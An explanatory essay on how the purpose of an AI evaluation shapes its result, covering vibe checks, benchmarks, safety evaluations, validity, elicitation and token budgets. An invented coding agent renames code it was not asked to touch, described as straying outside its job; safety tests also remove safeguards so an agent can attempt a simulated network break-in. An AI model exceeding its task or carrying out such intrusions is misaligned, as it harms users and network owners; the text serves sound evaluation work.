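# How the purpose of an AI evaluation shapes its result: vibe checks, capability benchmarks and safety evaluations

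## Three kinds of evaluation and the questions they answer

Evaluating an AI model means observing how it behaves in order to support a claim about it. Most of the models evaluated are large language models, which read and write text. Many work as agents, running inside software that lets them use tools and carry out a job over many steps. People evaluate models to choose a tool, follow progress in the field, meet a legal duty or decide whether to release a new model to the public. In an informal check, or "vibe check", someone types in a few questions and forms an impression of the answers. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. In a safety evaluation, evaluators look for signs that the model could do serious harm.

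The vocabulary does not distinguish these activities well. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and found research communities working in isolation, with conflicting terms. Developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to mean tests of whether a system is safe to deploy, while a firm considering adopting the system uses the same phrase to mean tests of whether it can take over a particular task.

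### One coding agent, three testers

Suppose a company has a new coding agent in limited release. Given a bug report, the agent reads the software project, edits files and runs commands until it has a fix. Three people test it. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

An engineer tries an AI model on six bugs from her own week's work. It fixes five, but it also renames things she did not ask it to touch. Checking its changes takes her longer than writing them herself would have, so she goes back to her old tool.

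A buyer at a large firm has to pick one coding agent for 400 programmers. He tests a new agent and its main rival on 500 old bugs, giving each agent the same time and budget per bug. He counts a bug as fixed when the project's automated tests pass. The new agent fixes 61% and the rival 54%, so he recommends the new one.

The developer wants to know whether the agent could do serious harm. Its safety team builds a simulated company network, takes a version of the model without refusal training, and tells the agent to break in. The agent succeeds in 3 of 40 attempts. The developer delays the wider release until it has better monitoring.

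The engineer, the buyer and the developer each tested the agent properly, and they judged it mediocre, good and dangerous respectively. These verdicts seem to conflict only because they are so short. The engineer is claiming that the agent takes up more time than it saves on work like hers. The buyer is claiming that it fixes more bugs of a certain kind than one named rival does under equal limits. The developer is claiming that it can sometimes break into a certain kind of network when someone tells it to and nothing stops it. All three claims can be true of the same agent at once. A real contradiction would require two people to disagree about the same claim, for example if a second buyer tested both agents on the same 500 bugs under the same limits and found the rival well ahead.

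People make mistakes when they use an evaluation's result to answer a question it didn't test. The engineer never saw the agent attack anything during her week of use, but she never asked it to, so her experience is no evidence that it can't. The buyer's 61% includes fixes that the engineer would have sent back. And 3 successes in 40 would be a very poor record for a tool, but they are enough for the developer to conclude that the agent can carry out an attack.

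### What the terms mean

The engineer carried out a vibe check, which means she judged a model by using it on her own tasks, without a fixed test set or scoring rule. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines a vibe check by two things the user adapts to her own needs, what she tests and how she judges the answer. In coding, she might choose the type of task and how much background to supply, then judge whether the explanation is clear and whether the code is ready for production. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner said that nothing could replace this informal check as a first step.

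The buyer ran a capability benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule for measuring and comparing what models can do. Because the test stays the same, the tester can attribute differences in results to the systems themselves, as Burden and colleagues explain. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, works much like the buyer's test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that an agent receives bug reports from popular open-source Python projects, and a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking those that already worked.

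The developer carried out a safety evaluation, a test meant to show whether a model could cause serious harm, whether it tends to, or whether its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring what it does. The coding agent needs a different test for each of the three aims, because it could do well on any one and badly on the rest. The first tests whether the agent can break into a network if it tries, the second whether it strays outside its assigned project when nobody told it to, and the third whether the finished product refuses a user who asks for malware.

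Each tester wanted to assess a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as usefulness, bug-fixing ability or the capacity to do harm. Such a quality is called a construct, and the tester infers it from the behaviour she sees. Each tester also had a choice to make at the end. A choice to release, buy, restrict, delay or withdraw a model, or a product built on one, is called a deployment decision.

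### Testing a model and testing a product

The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software around a model during a test: its tools, memory, prompts and limits. It assembles what the model reads, carries out the commands the model writes, retries after errors and determines when to stop. Anthropic notes that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. Two products built on the same model can therefore feel completely different, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out about commercial coding tools.

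The effect on scores can be large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness, and 55.4% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. This 9.5-point gap for the same model is far wider than the 2 to 4 points that research papers commonly present as a meaningful advance. The paper also criticises how people read such a score in three incompatible ways: as a fact about the model, as a measure of progress in the field and as a guide to which agent to deploy.

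Which of the two figures is right depends on who will use it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) says evaluators must choose at the start whether to measure the complete system as people will use it or to isolate what the model contributes. A buyer whose programmers will work in Claude Code needs the higher figure, because the harness comes with the purchase. A researcher testing whether one model has improved on another would treat the harness's contribution as error and try to remove it. The same study also found that changing the harness can alter which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score, so two products with equal benchmark scores may still fix different bugs.

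A product also includes more than the model and its harness. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes three nested levels: the model, the agent (model plus harness) and the deployed system, which includes the agents, the people who operate them and the organisation they work in. Introducing an agent changes who decides what and who knows what, and testing the model or a single agent alone doesn't reveal those effects. In the buyer's firm, programmers might start approving fixes without reading them, which testing on his 500 bugs would not show. Van der Maden and colleagues similarly distinguish model-level from product-level evaluation. The nineteen practitioners they interviewed mostly built on other companies' models, and one was working on a system that writes up clinical conversations, where a single wrong word can change the meaning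 of a whole report.

Safety results have the same problem. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's output changes with the mode of interaction and access to web search. A tester who works with the model only through a programming interface, which most users never use, cannot tell whether the safeguards work the same way in the product. The developer of the coding agent therefore has reason to test both the product with its safeguards on, which is what customers will get, and the bare model, because somebody may find a way round the safeguards or put the model into a more powerful harness.

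### The three kinds side by side

| Kind | Question asked | What the tester observes | Typical sample size | Who judges | Costlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe check | Does it suit my work? | Answers to the tester's own prompts, and the effort of using them | A few prompts to a few dozen | The user | Adopting a tool after a few lucky answers |
| Capability benchmark | Which system does more of these tasks? | Share of a fixed task set completed | Dozens to hundreds of agent tasks; 1,000 or more short questions | Automatic tests or an answer key, sometimes another model | Overrating a system and relying on it |
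| Safety evaluation | Could it do serious harm, or could its safeguards fail? | The worst behaviour found, and how often it occurs | A few long attempts to thousands of prompts | Experts, often with automatic graders | Missing a danger that exists |

The sample sizes are rough. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) puts most benchmarks at 1,000 to 100,000 items and says that evaluations needing expensive expert judgement often have fewer than 1,000. Sets of agent tasks tend to be smaller because each task takes longer to write and run. Anthropic advises product teams to begin with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent have effects big enough to show up in a small sample. People rarely count the prompts in a vibe check. In some safety evaluations, the sample size is the number of participants, as in uplift studies, which compare how well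 people do a task with and without a model's help.

Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a system depends on the question being asked. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists what can go wrong in each direction. People who overestimate a system can deploy it too soon, rely on it too heavily and then lose trust in it. Underestimating it can make people complacent, so that they spend too little on safety and miss useful applications. Overestimating is worse for the buyer, because 400 programmers will have to use what he chooses. Underestimating is worse for the developer who asks whether the agent can break into a network, but when she tests the safeguards, the dangerous error is overestimating them. Neither mistake matters much for the engineer, because she will probably notice it within a week and can easily change her mind.

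### Where the kinds overlap

These three kinds of evaluation overlap more than the table suggests. Many safety evaluations take the form of a benchmark, with a fixed set of questions, a scoring rule and a single final score. Burden and colleagues cite a project that used language models to write a large, standardised set of questions about how models behave, to give assurance about safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks differ fundamentally from ordinary ones because they measure a model's potential for harm rather than how well it performs, and somebody has to decide what counts as harm. That seems right, but the difference is in what people want to learn from the score, and the questions themselves may look the same.

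The same test can serve as both a capability benchmark and a safety evaluation. If an agent does well on a set of automatically scored hacking exercises, a security firm that wants an agent to test its clients' defences will see a reason to buy it, while the agent's developer may see a reason to restrict access.

Safety tests also begin informally. In red-teaming, people (or other programs) try to provoke a system into bad behaviour, adjusting their approach to its responses. There is usually no answer key, so they judge the responses themselves, much as the engineer did. A tester who finds a worrying answer can write a fixed set of prompts based on it and run them on every later model.

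To identify the sort of evaluation she is looking at, a reader has to ask what the tester was trying to find out and what would follow from the answer, because the format does not show it. Bordes and colleagues ask evaluators to write down the purpose because a method that suits one purpose may be inadequate for another. A team improving a model wants speed and detailed diagnosis. Someone choosing between models needs standardisation, and whoever approves a release should prefer a cautious test that covers rare but serious failures. These aims often conflict within a single test.

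### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation that is going to inform a decision passes through six steps.

1. Purpose. The tester settles why she is testing and what choice the result will serve. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators, puts this first because it affects everything that follows, down to how they score and report the results.
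2. Construct. She says what quality she wants to know about, and what she is leaving out. The buyer's construct is the ability to fix bugs in code like his firm's. It does not include how pleasant the agent is to work with.
3. Conditions. She chooses the tasks, the harness, the time and number of attempts, and whether the safeguards are on. The developer took refusals out of the picture because it was asking about ability. To learn whether the safeguards hold, it would have to leave them on.
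4. Scoring. She turns behaviour into a result, and sets the bar that the result has to clear. Van der Maden and colleagues treat these as separate decisions, since a way of measuring accuracy does not settle how much accuracy is enough.
5. Interpretation. She works out what claim the result supports. A lead of seven points on 500 old bugs is evidence about bugs of that sort, in that harness. Anything wider needs a further argument.
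6. Decision. Somebody acts on the claim, together with matters no test covers, such as price, the law and what the alternatives are.

Teams on real projects return to earlier steps, since a few informal trials often show them what their construct should have been. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists much the same elements in no fixed order.

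Official guidance covers the early steps in more detail than the last ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes the interpretation of results from its guide. The draft introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, goes as far as analysis and reporting. Yet companies and governments rely at least partly on these results when they make highly consequential decisions about releasing models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, one participant said it was generally unclear what should happen after a good or bad score, beyond a company being able to say that its product was fine.

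## From the purpose to what is measured

Testers in education and psychology worked on this problem long before anyone tested a language model. A university cannot observe an applicant's readiness for a physics degree, so it infers it from her exam marks. An employer who used the same marks to choose apprentice electricians would be making a different inference, which might be bad even if the university's is good.

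### Validity belongs to a use of the score

A test's validity therefore depends on what people want to conclude from its scores. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that testers validate a way of drawing inferences from scores, and that one test can support some inferences and not others. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), described validity as a judgement about how well the evidence supports both the interpretation of a score and the actions based on it, and he counted the consequences of those actions as part of the evidence. On this view, we can judge whether SWE-bench Verified is valid only in relation to a particular conclusion that someone wants to draw from it.

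Michael Kane, another testing theorist, turned the principle into a procedure, the argument-based approach. The tester writes down the claim she wants to make and every inference that leads to it from the behaviour she observed. Then she looks for evidence for each inference, especially the doubtful ones. The buyer of the coding agent makes four:

- The project's tests passed, so the agent fixed the bug. (This fails if the tests are faulty.)
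- The agent fixed 61% of these 500 bugs, so it would fix about 61% of all bugs of this kind.
- It did this on old bugs in a test setup, so it will do much the same on new bugs in the hands of his programmers.
- It beat its rival by seven points, so the firm should buy it.

The engineer's argument has a different weakness. She knows first-hand whether the fixes were useful to her, but she can infer little from six bugs about next month's. The developer claims only that the agent can break into a network of this kind, so its argument depends mostly on whether the simulated network resembles a real one.

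Testers traditionally distinguish content, criterion and construct validity. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) describes content validity as whether an instrument captures all the relevant aspects of a concept. If a third of the firm's bugs are in database code but none of the 500 bugs in the buyer's test are, his test has poor content validity for choosing the firm's tool.

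Criterion validity is how well a score agrees with an outcome people care about outside the test. To check it, the buyer could give several agents to a few teams for a month and see whether the agents that fixed more old bugs in the test also had more of their fixes accepted.

Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects the quality the tester intends to measure. NIST gives the example of claiming that a system is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured only its accuracy on maths problems. A model can answer a problem correctly because it saw a close copy in training. A tester who suspects this can change the numbers and wording and check whether the model is still as accurate.

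Messick treated evidence about content and about outside criteria as contributions to construct validity, and AI evaluators have good reason to do the same. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote Cronbach and Meehl as saying that construct validation is involved whenever a tester interprets a score as a measure of something with no operational definition. Most of what people want to know about a language model has no such definition.

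### Four levels between an idea and a number

Political scientists have the same trouble with words like "democracy". In 2001, Robert Adcock and David Collier set out four levels between such a word and a researcher's data. Wallach and colleagues apply these levels to generative AI, using the example of a team that wants to know how often a system produces demeaning text.

1. The background concept is everything that people mean by the term. Different people will count different things as demeaning.
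2. The systematised concept is the specific meaning that the team settles on. Wallach and colleagues consider even a one-sentence definition too broad here. They break it down into patterns of language, such as equating a social group with an animal, an object or a disease.
3. The instrument is the procedure that turns behaviour into data. In this case it could be a classifier, a program trained to spot each pattern in the system's output.
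4. The measurements are the results for individual cases, here a label on each output that records whether a pattern is present.

Separating the levels helps people see what they disagree about. If someone objects that the list of patterns leaves out a common kind of insult, the dispute is about the concept, and users and members of the affected groups can join it without knowing how a classifier works. If someone accepts the list but objects that the classifier misses half the cases, the dispute is a technical one about the instrument.

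According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both relied on crowdworkers, who were given only a high-level definition of a stereotype. The workers had to use their own ideas of what one was, and those ideas may have contradicted each other.

A tester has to define more than the concept. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, describe a measurement task as finding the amount of a concept in instances from a population, and they want evaluators to define the amount, the concept, the instances and the population. Suppose a company wants to know how often its search assistant produces stereotypes in ordinary use. If it counts them in conversations with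 red-teamers who were trying to provoke stereotypes, the figure will probably be far too high. Even with an excellent definition and classifier, the conversations come from the wrong population. The choice of instance also matters, because an answer may be recognizable as a stereotype only when read with the question.

### The coding agent, three times over

The engineer, the buyer and the developer start from much the same background concept, which is how good the agent is at working with software. Even breaking into a network draws on the skills used to fix bugs, such as reading unfamiliar code, running commands and trying again after an error.

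The engineer wants an agent that saves her more time on her own bugs than she spends checking its work. This is her systematised concept, although she probably never wrote it down. She may not have known how much she cared about tidy changes until the agent renamed things she had not asked it to touch. Chouldechova and colleagues allow for testers revising an earlier level because of what they find at a later one. Her instrument is six bugs and her own judgement, and her measurements are the six results and a sense of how long the checking took.

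The buyer decides to measure the share of bugs in the firm's code that an agent can fix without help, within a set time and budget. His definition leaves out how tidy the fixes are and how long they take to check, perhaps because he thought these minor or because no automated test would detect them. His instrument is the 500 old bugs, their tests and the harness. It gives him 1,000 measurements, a pass or a fail for each agent on each bug.

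The developer wants to know whether the agent can get from outside a company network to a protected file inside it with no human help. It has to decide whether finding a way in counts as success or whether the agent must read the file. Its instrument consists of the simulated network, a version of the model without refusal training, and a check on whether the agent reached the file. It also needs elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts, tools and settings until the model shows what it can do. The measurements are the results of the 40 attempts.

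The three paths diverge at the systematised concept, before anyone has chosen a task. More careful work on the instruments would not make them converge, as the renaming shows. The engineer counts the renaming as a fault, while the buyer counts the same fix as a success because the tests passed. The developer's break-in test does not count it either way, but if the developer had been measuring whether the agent strays outside its assigned job, the renaming would have been a small example of that.

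The records of a test can therefore be more useful to other people than its score. The engineer can't work out from the buyer's 61% how much tidying up she would have to do. But if the buyer kept the agent's changes for all 500 bugs, she could read 30 of them and find out.

### Naming the quantity before testing

A tester with a clear concept can still calculate the wrong number. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, borrow a solution from international guidelines for clinical trials. Under these guidelines, researchers should first define the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate. The question "Does the drug work?" is too vague because it doesn't specify which patients count or how to account for those who stop taking the drug.

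Binette and Reiter divide the estimand of an AI evaluation into four parts: the population of cases the result should cover, how to collect the data and deal with problems in it, the metric for each case, and how to combine the cases into one figure. The buyer's estimand might be the difference between the shares of next year's bugs that the two agents would fix within the agreed time and budget, with a crash counting as a failure. The seven-point lead is his estimate of that difference. After writing the estimand down, he can see that he has assumed next year's bugs will be like the old ones.

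Binette and Reiter are especially concerned with rank reversals, in which an evaluation puts the worse model first. If φ is the true performance of a model and φ̂ is the estimate of it, the probability of a reversal for models A and B is

P(rank{φ̂(A), φ̂(B)} ≠ rank{φ(A), φ(B)}),

or the chance that the estimates put the two models in a different order from their true performance.

One of their examples uses Format-Following, a benchmark of 494 items that ask a model to lay out data in a prescribed format. They sorted the questions into equal groups by how well a set of language models did on them, and dropped the hardest group because open-source models hardly ever succeeded there. They then compared two small models:

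| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 45% |

Which model wins depends on the mix of questions. On these figures, the two would tie if about 53% of the questions were easy. With 80% easy questions, Llama would lead by 77.6% to 73%. With 20%, Mistral would lead by 52% to 46.4%. A buyer who saw only an overall score would not know which mix it came from, or whether their own work was more like the easy questions or the hard ones. Each group had only about 165 questions if Binette and Reiter used the whole benchmark, so luck may explain part of the gaps. But the mix can change the ranking of any two models that have different strengths.

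A well-defined estimand can still be estimated badly. In another example, Binette and Reiter trained two simple models to predict house prices from samples of 2,000 Californian districts. They chose between the models using cross-validation, a standard method that tests a model on parts of the sample it was not trained on. Over 50,000 repetitions, they chose the worse model about 75% of the time. They had clearly defined the estimand as the average squared error over all 20,640 districts, but the samples tended to miss a few very unusual districts, where the worse model predicted absurd prices, some of them millions of dollars below zero. The buyer runs a similar risk if his 500 bugs include none of a rare type on which one of the agents does serious damage.

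In a statistical report, AI 800-3, NIST similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the benchmark represents. The two can differ and need different calculations, according to ExecutiveGov, a US trade news site. The buyer needs the accuracy on the wider range, because his programmers will be fixing bugs that are not in the benchmark. NIST tested its statistical method on 22 leading models and three common benchmarks.

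### What official guidance asks for

NIST published its guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It does not appear to have issued a final version. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the best-practice guide of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was complete. That guide still links to the NIST draft.

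NIST's draft begins with defining objectives and selecting benchmarks. According to ExecutiveGov, evaluators should state the construct they want to measure, how they intend to use the results, and whether a benchmark measures the construct directly or is a proxy for it. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

Once evaluators have settled why they are testing, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that they define precisely what they are measuring and consider whether the test measures it. They should also measure the component skills separately where they can. For instance, an agent may diagnose a bug correctly but fail to fix it because it cannot install the project's software, and a single score would not show why it failed.

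The Network also asks evaluators to record how each benchmark relates to what they want to know. For the developer of the coding agent, the simulated break-in is close to a direct measure. A quiz on hacking techniques is only conceptually related, so the developer would need an argument connecting quiz answers to real attacks. The Network suggests basing such arguments on use cases, expert knowledge and threat models, which are accounts of who might cause harm and how.

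Which mistake is worse depends on the purpose, and the Network illustrates this with software for screening job applicants. One firm may want to avoid missing any strong candidate, while another wants to keep out weak ones, so the same software could suit the first firm but not the second.

The Network warns that evaluators who score automatically tend to drift towards qualities a machine can score, even if they care more about something else. It therefore recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. If the buyer had asked a few engineers to read 50 of the fixes that passed, he would probably have learned about the renaming before he recommended the agent.

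Most of this guidance is advice, but the Network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects the system and not a flaw in the test, and external validity means the result holds outside test conditions.

A more recent NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes how an organisation can build an assessment around its own objectives. ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the organisation decides what to measure only after it has set out those objectives. In November 2026, NIST also asked for comments on a separate draft about uplift, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).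 "SI" is short for "super intelligence", a term the US government now uses for advanced AI.

### Could one broad benchmark serve every purpose?

One broad benchmark can be a good alternative to tailoring a test to each purpose, which is expensive. If every buyer tested agents on their own bugs, nobody could compare the results or tell whether this year's agents were better than last year's. With a shared test, researchers can see which methods work and build on them. NIST says that automated benchmarks can be particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money. The Network adds that earlier results on the same benchmark help evaluators validate their own results and put them in context.

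There is also a theoretical argument. People who do better than others on one maths exam usually do better on similar maths, which is why examiners talk about mathematical ability. Binette and Reiter observe that AI evaluators have borrowed this assumption from human testing. If it holds for language models, a broad benchmark measures an underlying ability, and anyone whose purpose depends on that ability can use the score.

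The assumption seems to be less reliable for models than for people. Llama and Mistral swapped ranks between the easy and hard questions of a single task. Binette and Reiter also cite studies in which the ranking of models depended on which of several equivalent phrasings the testers used, all about equally clear to a fluent English speaker. These results come from older models, and they matter most when two models have similar scores. A model with a very large lead on a broad benchmark is more likely to keep it on similar work.

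The best-known criticism of general benchmarks is *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. He finds rooms of oddly assorted objects and a door marked "everything else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues saw the same problem in ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers treated scores on them as signs of progress towards general abilities, but a finite collection cannot cover an open-ended ability, and the choice of contents was partly arbitrary. Raji and colleagues did not object to benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks.

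Later research supports much of the criticism, although models and benchmarks have changed a great deal since 2021. Branford and Kraft report on a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. More than half used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or none at all. For slightly under half, the makers had published no justification or evidence that the benchmark measured that concept. Branford and Kraft also cite an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets. Several contained too many questions about men and about Western places, so a model could do well on them and still know little about the rest of the world.

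Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. The review doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a benchmark with no published evidence of validity may still measure what its makers intended. But anyone using it for a new purpose can't assume that it does.

Branford and Kraft's own criticism is mostly about the influence of benchmarks. When enough people adopt a benchmark, it becomes a standard, and developers start building models to do well on it. Their example is RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts for measuring how often a model produces toxic text. It relies on an automatic scoring service with known biases, yet evaluators widely accept its scores. Messick would have considered these effects when judging validity. They are a reason to be careful about using one broad benchmark for everything, because any gap in it would affect every decision.

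A broad benchmark can still serve several purposes if each user can justify using it for their own. A buyer with twenty coding agents to choose from could use public scores to rule out the weakest fifteen, assuming only that agents far behind on public bugs are unlikely to do best on his own. To choose between the best two, he needs to test them on his own 500 bugs. The developer cannot conclude from a middling coding score that its agent is unable to break into a network. But if a new version scores much higher than the last, the developer has good reason to run the break-in test again.

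## Test conditions: equal settings, ordinary use or best effort

When the developer of the coding agent runs its break-in test on a new version, it has to decide how much help to give the agent. It could keep the old prompts and limits, so that any change in the result comes from the model. It could also set the agent up as customers will, or spend weeks looking for the prompts and tools that get the most out of the new version. Each setup may give a different success rate, and each rate would be the right one for some purpose.

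Testers use identical settings to compare models. The buyer gave both agents the same time and budget per bug because he could not have interpreted a lead if one agent had twice the budget. Testers use settings like those of real users to predict how useful a model will be, and the engineer got these by using the agent on her own work. To find out what a model could do, testers try to get the best performance they can from it. An attacker who gets hold of the agent will keep adjusting it until it works or he gives up, so a test with default settings could miss what he would find.

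The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes how a model produces its answers from how the tester scores them. The scoring should always be the same for every model. Whether the prompts and settings should also be the same depends on what the tester wants to learn, because a tester who uses a prompt that suits a model badly learns little about what that model could do with a better one.

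| Setting | Equal settings | Ordinary use | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Same wording for every model | What users type | Whatever worked best in trials |
| Tools | Same for every model | Those in the product | Any that help |
| Reasoning effort | Same level for every model | The product's usual level | Whichever level scores highest |
| Token budget | Same cap | What users would pay for | Raised until the score stops rising |
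| Attempts | Same number | Often one, perhaps with a correction | Many |
| Provider | Full-quality service for every model | The one the user will buy from | Whichever runs the model best |
| Safeguards | On for all or off for all | On | Off, or bypassed |

(A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Testers measure how much work a model does by counting the tokens it reads and writes.)

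No single run can fill all three columns, if only because the safeguards are either on or off. But a tester can sometimes avoid an extra run by setting a large token budget and recording how many tokens each success took. She can then work out what the score would have been at any smaller budget, assuming the agent would have worked the same way with fewer tokens.

### What each setting does

Prompts and tools affect both what a model attempts and how well it does. Some tools also spoil a test. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes reasoning benchmarks, turns tools off by default. It specifically rules out web search because searches could leak private test material to the web.

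Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More effort always costs more per step and usually helps, but how much it helps depends on the subject.

A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit answers repeatedly to the same task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, submissions after the first raised the share of tasks with at least one correct answer by 9.3 percentage points when the models got no feedback, and by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right. A user who doesn't know the right answer can't give that feedback and has to decide which answer to believe. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, which they considered closer to real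 use, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On a set of medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

The provider is the company whose computers run the model. Two providers can offer a model under the same name but with different abilities, because one has compressed it to save money or limits how much text it can read at once. The Network advises testers to compare a few early results with published scores and to investigate any large difference. Results also vary by chance from one run to the next, even with the model's randomness set to zero, so testers need to run each task several times.

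Safeguards can determine the result of an evaluation. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but it ran the test without the safeguards it uses in production. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the version it was releasing would refuse to write even a demonstration attack. The score is therefore evidence of what Astra could do for someone who got past the safeguards, but it doesn't show what a security firm with an ordinary account would get.

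### Elicitation, step by step

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists common elicitation techniques. Testers can ask the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing the computing power used for training five- to twentyfold would.

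Best-effort tests require the most elicitation, but tests for the other two purposes need some too. A tester who wants to predict ordinary use still has to make sure a poor setup isn't limiting the model's performance in ways no real user would tolerate.

The Network recommends that testers divide their tasks into three sets with no task in common:

1. An exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 tasks. The tester tries things by hand and reads what the model does. She may find that it has misunderstood the instructions or that a tool is broken.
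2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks. She uses it to choose between prompts, tools and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20–30%. She doesn't look at it until she has finished tuning, and she reports only the results from this set.

Throughout, she writes down each change, why she made it and what it did to the results, including the settings she tried and dropped.

The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb. The number of tasks in the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more, so someone with a very large collection doesn't need to use 70% of it for tuning. With a small collection, the split can leave too few tasks for a reliable comparison. If the buyer tuned both agents on 400 of his 500 bugs, he would have only 100 left to compare them on, and a seven-point lead on 100 bugs could easily be luck.

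The third set has to stay untouched because part of any improvement from tuning is luck. If a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 50%, the best score will probably be about 59% by chance alone. Reporting that score would overstate the winning prompt's success rate by about nine points, since the prompt would score about 50% on 100 new tasks.

Tuning can also fit a setup so closely to particular tasks that it fails on others. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 played an ARC Prize game benchmark using a hand-built harness. The model scored 97.1% in a game environment the harness's builders knew and 0% in an unfamiliar one.

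The developer's break-in test is vulnerable to this because all 40 attempts were on one simulated network. If the developer improved its prompts by watching the agent fail there, the prompts might become hints about that network. It would need to tune them on several networks and keep another for the final test.

### How the budget changes the result

Testers have always limited how long an agent can work, since computing time costs money. These limits had little effect on older models' results, because the agents lost track of what they were doing and mostly wasted extra tokens. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that this had changed for recent models, at least on cyber tasks. Models from November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes runs of up to 50 million tokens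 each, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns.

When the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the agents solved about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so each gain of that size cost twice as much as the last. Still, a 50-million-token run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Many criminals could afford that, so a low score at a small budget is poor evidence that a model is safe.

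AISI warned that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it couldn't fully separate the contributions of the model and the harness. Test settings also affected Lyptus Research's later estimate of GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a set success rate. The Decoder reports that the estimate rose from 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

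In *More compute, more capability*, AISI made similar estimates for its own cyber tasks, requiring an 80% chance of success. The horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. One reason is that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

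There is still a good case for a small cap. AISI's published series of cyber horizons uses 2.5 million tokens for every model. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI does this to keep the results comparable, and because without the cap the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. But even when every model gets the same budget, the size of that budget affects how fast progress seems to be. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so over the past year AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

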